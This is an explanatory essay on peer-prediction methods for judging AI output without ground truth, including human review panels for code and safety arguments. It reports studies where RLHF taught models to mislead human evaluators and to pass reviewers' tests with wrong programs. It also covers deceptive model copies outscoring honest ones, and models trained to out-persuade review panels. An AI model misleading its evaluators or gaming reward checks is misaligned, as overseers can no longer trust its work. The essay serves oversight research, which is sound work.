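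The researchers say the correlations are low because correctness is all-or-nothing while the scores vary continuously, but this can explain only part of the shortfall. If half the answers were correct and the scores followed a bell curve, a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

Scores seem to track accuracy better when averaged by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50 overall and at least 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems to work best in subjects where people can often check the answers without it.

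### When most participants are deceptive

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues also test groups of four Llama-3.1-8B copies in which one, two or three were told to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better.

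With the smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies scored higher unless three of the four were deceptive, in which case the results were mixed. The researchers also calculated what each copy would have scored if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With this expert, a copy scored higher on average by being honest, however many of the others were deceptive. This is encouraging for training, where a model responds to its own reward, but an evaluator ranking models needs the honest ones to score higher than the deceptive ones.

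These copies followed the same instructions without coordinating. Models that agreed on a particular false answer would probably be harder to catch. In slides about the paper, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group to make collusion harder, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They propose the same remedy for the problem that a participant earns nothing for revealing information nobody else has.

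### When most participants share a mistake

A false answer can win without collusion. The slides include a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does it make? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. The puzzle appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, and the test's writers got it wrong.

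Suppose ten honest models answer, and seven say three. The expert can't solve the puzzle. It starts by giving each answer a 50% chance, and after seeing one model's answer it gives an 80% chance that the next model will agree. A source then earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for each model that agrees with it, and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for each one that doesn't. The totals are

- for a model that says three: 6 × 0.470 − 3 × 0.916 = 0.07
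- for a model that says four: 2 × 0.470 − 7 × 0.916 = −5.47

Training on these scores would teach the models to say three. The result would be the same if the seven had agreed to lie.

A better-informed expert could reverse the result, even if it still couldn't solve the puzzle. Suppose it has learned that models are usually tricked by this kind of question, and predicts that 90% of them will say three. After seeing a three it raises this to 92%, and after seeing a four it lowers it to 72%. A model that says three would score −0.54 and one that says four would score 0.50. As with the Bayesian truth serum, an answer scores well when it is more common than expected, so the expert has to be able to predict the participants' likely mistakes.

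Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

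*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Letting the models talk to each other may not help. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that discussion makes groups of certain models confident in false claims, and that it makes little difference which models communicate with which. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

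### Scoring written text

Researchers had already used language models to apply peer prediction to text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored written peer reviews by how well a model could use one review to predict another. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a benchmark for language models that review scientific papers. Its score, GEM, is the same difference in log probabilities that Qiu and colleagues use. The text to be predicted is a human review, which doesn't have to be especially good.

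Reviews of the same paper resemble each other in topic and style as well as in judgment, so a model might score well by restating the abstract. A language model therefore first rewrites every review in a standard style. In a variant called GEM-S, the predicting model is also given the abstract, both when it predicts with the other review and when it predicts without it, so a review scores only for what it adds to the abstract.

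Both versions of GEM agreed with human quality ratings about as well as GPT-4o's grades did. They were the only measures tested whose scores fell significantly for every kind of damage to a review's content. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's grades but not the GEM scores.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a simpler test in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They show a model two responses and ask whether both are about the same source, such as the same paper. If the model correctly labels 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Responses generic enough to fit any source score zero. This resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with a language model deciding what counts as a match. However, a review that describes a paper accurately but reaches the wrong verdict would still be easy to match. The number of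 comparisons also grows with the square of the number of models. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) tries to reduce the number needed.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with language-model judges on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges agreed best with human ratings. The paper also tested changes that added no information, such as adding filler or making every claim more extreme, and found that some could raise the judges' grades. The most robust measure was a new one that splits the reference text into separate claims, asks a model whether the response supports each, and then subtracts the response's support for claims taken from an unrelated text.

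Xu and colleagues prove that no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than twice the error in estimating mutual information. But they warn that this error may be large for manipulated text, which can be very unlike the text the estimating model normally handles. Their tests are also fairly lenient. A measure passes if its average doesn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and one data set has only 50 texts, too few to reveal a small increase. They also chose the manipulations in advance, whereas a model trained to maximise the score could discover others.

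### Labels that predict each other

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use mutual predictability to label thousands of statements as true or false without human help. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

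where α sets the balance between the two parts. Labelling every statement "true" would make the labels very predictable, so the method also penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. On a task that involved choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the method almost always gave every example the same label when the researchers removed this penalty.

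The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, correcting contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that raises U and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. These models were 77.0% accurate at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The models trained on the method's labels chose the better chatbot reply with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from human raters.

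The method can find only distinctions that the model already associates with the task. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The answers matched this preference no more often than chance, because nothing in the question pointed to the sun.

They also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, doing better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. In the first version of the paper, published by the AI company Anthropic, a chatbot based on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart in 60% of comparisons. Another Anthropic model scored the chatbots in both cases, so neither result shows which chatbot people would prefer.

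In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that mutual predictability may contribute less than these results suggest. Showing models a few examples with random labels made the task clearer, and this alone achieved 53% to 93% of the improvement that came from showing many examples with correct labels. Reusing a model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions raised the figure to between 83% and 100%. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000 raised accuracy by about ten percentage points with correct labels, but usually not at all with labels from their simple methods.

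They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop it. On TruthfulQA, the check for contradictions used the correct answers to decide which statements had to share a label. Wen and colleagues report that accuracy there was only moderately worse without the check, so this leak probably doesn't explain the whole result.

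*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that such methods all look for answers that are jointly likely according to the original model, and that this improves accuracy when the model already approximates the process that produced the data well. If the model has absorbed a consistent set of errors about a subject, the most coherent answers could repeat those errors.

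*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a practical problem. It tests several related methods, including a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less computation. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points when a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions at random. When the task was to judge whether political claims were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

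## Human reviewers of AI work that no one can check

People who train and supervise AI systems make many judgments like those in the reviewer example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers from a language model and pick the better one, and developers train the model to write more like the chosen answers. Programmers decide whether to accept code that an AI agent wrote. Before a company releases a powerful model, a handful of specialists may have to judge a written argument that the model is safe. All these judgments take effect long before anyone can establish whether they were right.

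### How often reviewers approve wrong work

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table shows how often people approved the answers, depending on what else they saw.

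| Shown with the answer | Approved when right | Approved when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues emphasise that a one-sided argument persuades people to accept wrong answers, but it raised approval of right answers by more. Approval was therefore better evidence that an answer was right with the argument than without it. Each group had only 25 people, and most of the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

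Professional programmers report similar trouble. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in summer 2026. Since AI began writing code, 47% said they more often failed to review code as thoroughly as they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common according to 40% and less common according to 26%. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the fix. These are developers' impressions rather than error rates, and they leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

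Some AI-written code gets no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Of these, 61% received no review, and AI systems alone reviewed 59% of the rest. However, in projects that received changes from both people and agents, at least one person reviewed 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. The comments differed more, since about a quarter of what people wrote on the AI-written changes was instructions to an AI agent.

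RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models far weaker than today's. People given three minutes to judge an answer about a long text approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after, although the model had hardly become more accurate. Programmers given ten minutes per program approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after. The training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how the programmers checked them. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the programmers wrote. On another task, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both evaluators' ratings and the amount of misleading language.

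### What a second question adds

A company could add one question to the review form, asking what share of the other reviewers will approve the work. In the reviewer example, where true claims convince 90% of reviewers and false ones 60%, the company could then use the surprisingly popular rule to tell true claims from false ones.

Now suppose AI systems write more persuasive false claims, and the reviewers know it. The last column shows roughly how many independent reviewers the rule needs to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%.

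| False claims convince | Convinced reviewers predict | Unconvinced reviewers predict | Gap between approval and prediction | Approval needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 13.2 points | 75% | 30 |
| 80% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 85% | 175 |
| 85% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 2.5 points | 87.5% | 550 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | No threshold works | No number is enough |

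If f is the share of reviewers whom a false claim convinces, the number needed is about

2.7 × f(1 − f) ÷ [(0.9 − f)/2]²

The numerator reflects how much the vote varies by chance, and the denominator is the squared distance from f to the threshold. The factor 2.7 comes from the 5% error rate. Because the distance is squared, a modest improvement in persuasion requires a much larger panel. When f rises from 60% to 80%, the company needs about six times as many reviewers.

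The predictions also have to be more accurate. If every reviewer overestimated approval by six percentage points, the rule would still work in the first row. In the second row, a claim would need 91% approval, so the rule would reject true claims along with false ones.

In the last row, convinced and unconvinced reviewers both give the claim a 50% chance of being true. Their votes and predictions provide no information about whether it is true, because true and false claims are equally likely to convince them. No payment rule can fix this, even if every reviewer reports honestly. The company would have to pay for a different kind of evidence, such as the results of running the code or repeating the experiment.

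*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI pushes science in this direction, because developers optimise it to produce output that people find plausible. It cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about who wrote an abstract, but this is still very different from the case in the last row of the table.

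The exam study gives more realistic rates. The same formula applies, with the approval rate for right answers in place of 0.9. The surprisingly popular rule would need about 700 reviewers if they saw only the answer, about 100 if they saw a one-sided argument, and about 60 if they saw arguments on both sides. With arguments on both sides, a majority vote would also work in principle, since only 46.9% approved wrong answers, but it would need about 700 reviewers. These figures are optimistic because they treat all wrong answers as equally convincing, and the rule can fail on an unusually persuasive one.

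### Tests on people who label and compare

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They used 10,461 questions about which of two language models' answers was better. Two ordinary annotators and two experts had judged each one. They replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats, which copied GPT-4's choices, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer.

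Their score extends correlated agreement, one of the multi-question rules, as Kong and Schoenebeck suggested for polished papers. The organiser first gets GPT-4's answer to every question, then compares annotators only across questions that GPT-4 answered the same way, so copying GPT-4 should earn almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each scoring method gave a real annotator a higher score than a cheat. The new score did so 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, ordinary correlated agreement was right at most 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The equivalent figure for the new score was 77%. On 3,459 social media comments labelled for toxicity and similar qualities, the improvement was only one or two points.

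These results support using the score to find careless annotators. They don't show that it makes anyone more careful, because nobody's pay depended on it. The organiser also used the same model as the cheats. When their models differed, the copied answers often still had a lot in common with human ones. An annotator who forms an opinion and then blends it with a model's answer might also earn more than an honest one.

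Comparisons pose a further problem because the multi-question rules assume that the questions are alike and unconnected. Someone who knows that answer A beats B and B beats C can guess that A beats C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use this connection to set payments. Suppose a reviewer says that A is better than B. She gains if a colleague prefers C to B, and loses if another colleague prefers C to A. If she really prefers A, she should think that C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so she can expect to earn more by answering honestly.

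They tried the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of people would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Again, nobody was paid.

Work on the Bayesian truth serum has mostly moved from people to machines. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) adapts the surprisingly popular rule to groups of machine-learning models, and Faltings reports that it made them significantly more accurate. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train a language model, scoring responses in groups of 64.

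None of these studies asked reviewers of AI output to predict each other's verdicts, or paid them according to a peer prediction score. Faltings wrote in 2023 that nobody had used the original form of peer prediction in practice. The case for using predicted answers in AI oversight therefore depends on results from other tasks, such as naming state capitals and judging science statements.

### Reviewers who consult the same assistant

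In the survey of developers, 82% had used AI to review code. If many reviewers consult the same assistant, their verdicts are no longer independent. Suppose the assistant is as accurate as one reviewer in the original example, so it approves 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Some of the panel copy it and the rest judge for themselves, with nobody adjusting their predictions. When the assistant wrongly approves a false claim, the share of the panel that approves is

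c + (1 − c) × 0.6

where c is the share who copy. This passes the 75% threshold once c exceeds 37.5%. Beyond that point, the assistant's verdict decides the outcome, whichever way it goes. A panel of a thousand is then right only 65% of the time, the same as one reviewer working alone.

Banning assistants would have a drawback too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their criticisms were factually correct six to ten percentage points less often. An organiser can keep the assistant's help and still learn what reviewers think independently by asking for a verdict and a prediction first, then letting reviewers consult the assistant and revise their verdicts.

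### Differences in values

Annotators who compare answers may disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70% prefer a cautious answer and 30% a bold one, and nobody has misread anything. Because of the false consensus effect, the first group predicts that 75% will choose the cautious answer and the second predicts 60%. The average prediction is 70.5%, slightly above the actual 70%, so the surprisingly popular rule picks the bold answer even though the majority made no error.

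Payments have the same problem. Faltings says the correlated agreement method doesn't suit subjective questions. Chen and colleagues warn that their rule may fail when preferences are polarised, because someone in the minority can earn more by hiding her view. Developers may not know how much their annotators disagree. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major RLHF papers don't report how often annotators agreed.

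### Small panels

Only five people may be qualified to judge a safety argument. With five reviewers in the original example, the surprisingly popular rule would require four approvals to accept a claim. It would accept a false claim 34% of the time, while majority vote would accept one 68% of the time. Even 34% is far too often for a decision about releasing a dangerous system.

In a panel this small, one false prediction can change the result. If three of the five reviewers approve a false claim and one of them predicts 0% approval, the average prediction drops from 73% to 58% and the rule accepts the claim. Using the median prediction prevents this, because the median is still 66%, above the actual approval of 60%. The median would not protect the panel against several reviewers acting together.

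### Systems trained against the score

The varied example assumed that reviewers know how persuasive false claims have become. Training could make that knowledge out of date. Suppose false claims now convince 80% of reviewers, but reviewers still believe the figure is 60%. Their predictions of how many others will accept a given false claim average 76%, so every false claim looks surprisingly popular and a large panel accepts them all. If a developer also used the panel's verdicts as a training reward, the model would be rewarded for persuading more reviewers than the panel expected.

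*RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators see the consequences of an answer before they rate it, and reports that this significantly reduces the problem. In its experiments, an AI model simulates the consequences. That may work for a shopping recommendation, but it is less reassuring for a safety argument, because the simulation could contain the same mistake as the argument.

### A design that combines the methods

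A company with a steady flow of code or model answers could put the pieces together like this:

1. **Separate facts from preferences.** Ask "Does this code delete user files?" apart from "Which answer do you prefer?", and use the steps below only for the first kind of question. For preferences, report how opinion divides.
2. **Collect verdicts and predictions independently.** Each reviewer works alone and answers both questions before seeing an assistant or a colleague's comments. Where an AI system supplies arguments, it should argue both sides. The small exam study supports that modestly.
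3. **Check a random sample and pay for accuracy on it.** Pay a flat fee for everything else, as Gao and colleagues did in their university class.
4. **Use the predictions to choose extra checks.** Send a claim to an expert when the vote and the surprisingly popular rule disagree, or when someone rejects it and predicts that most others will approve. That person may have found a flaw that the others missed.
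5. **Tell reviewers what the checks found.** They need to know how often false claims convince people, or their predictions will go out of date.

Random checks have the strongest support as an incentive, since they use the ground truth. In the original example, a reviewer who approves everything is right half the time, and one who reads the work is right 65% of the time. To make an hour's reading worth $50, the company must pay an average of $217 per review, plus the cost of the checks, compared with about $1,160 under the multi-question rule. If it checks one claim in 20, the bonus for a correct verdict on a checked claim is about $6,700.

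When most of the work is sound, this payment can reward reviewers for not reading it. If 90% of claims are true, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time, while honest verdicts are right only 85% of the time. The company can avoid this by planting enough known errors that about half of the claims it pays for are false, as long as the planted errors look like real ones.

The checks must include claims that nobody doubted. If the company checked only disputed claims, reviewers could avoid all scrutiny by approving everything, and the company would never find a flaw that the whole panel missed. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares expert checks with a cheaper method, which repeats questions to see whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers. This method can detect annotators who answer at random, but not those who are consistently wrong.

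The random checks also show whether the votes still carry information. With one verdict per claim, the company would need to check about 100 true and 100 false claims to distinguish approval rates of 90% and 80% from equal rates. If the rates have converged, the company should stop relying on votes, however many reviewers it has.

Step 4 has the least direct evidence, because the experiments on the surprisingly popular rule did not involve AI systems trained to persuade. Using the rule only to choose what to check limits the harm from its errors, because a wrong flag wastes an expert's time but does not lead to any work being approved.

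A single safety argument fits this design less well, because there is no steady flow of similar cases and no way to check the conclusion in time. The company can still divide the argument into smaller claims, some of which can be checked. For instance, after the argument is complete, one of the evaluations it cites can be chosen at random for an expert to rerun.

A company could test the whole scheme on tasks whose answers it knows but its reviewers don't. The useful comparison is with a panel that has the same budget but uses random checks alone, because asking for predictions takes up reviewers' time, and the money spent on that time could fund more checks.
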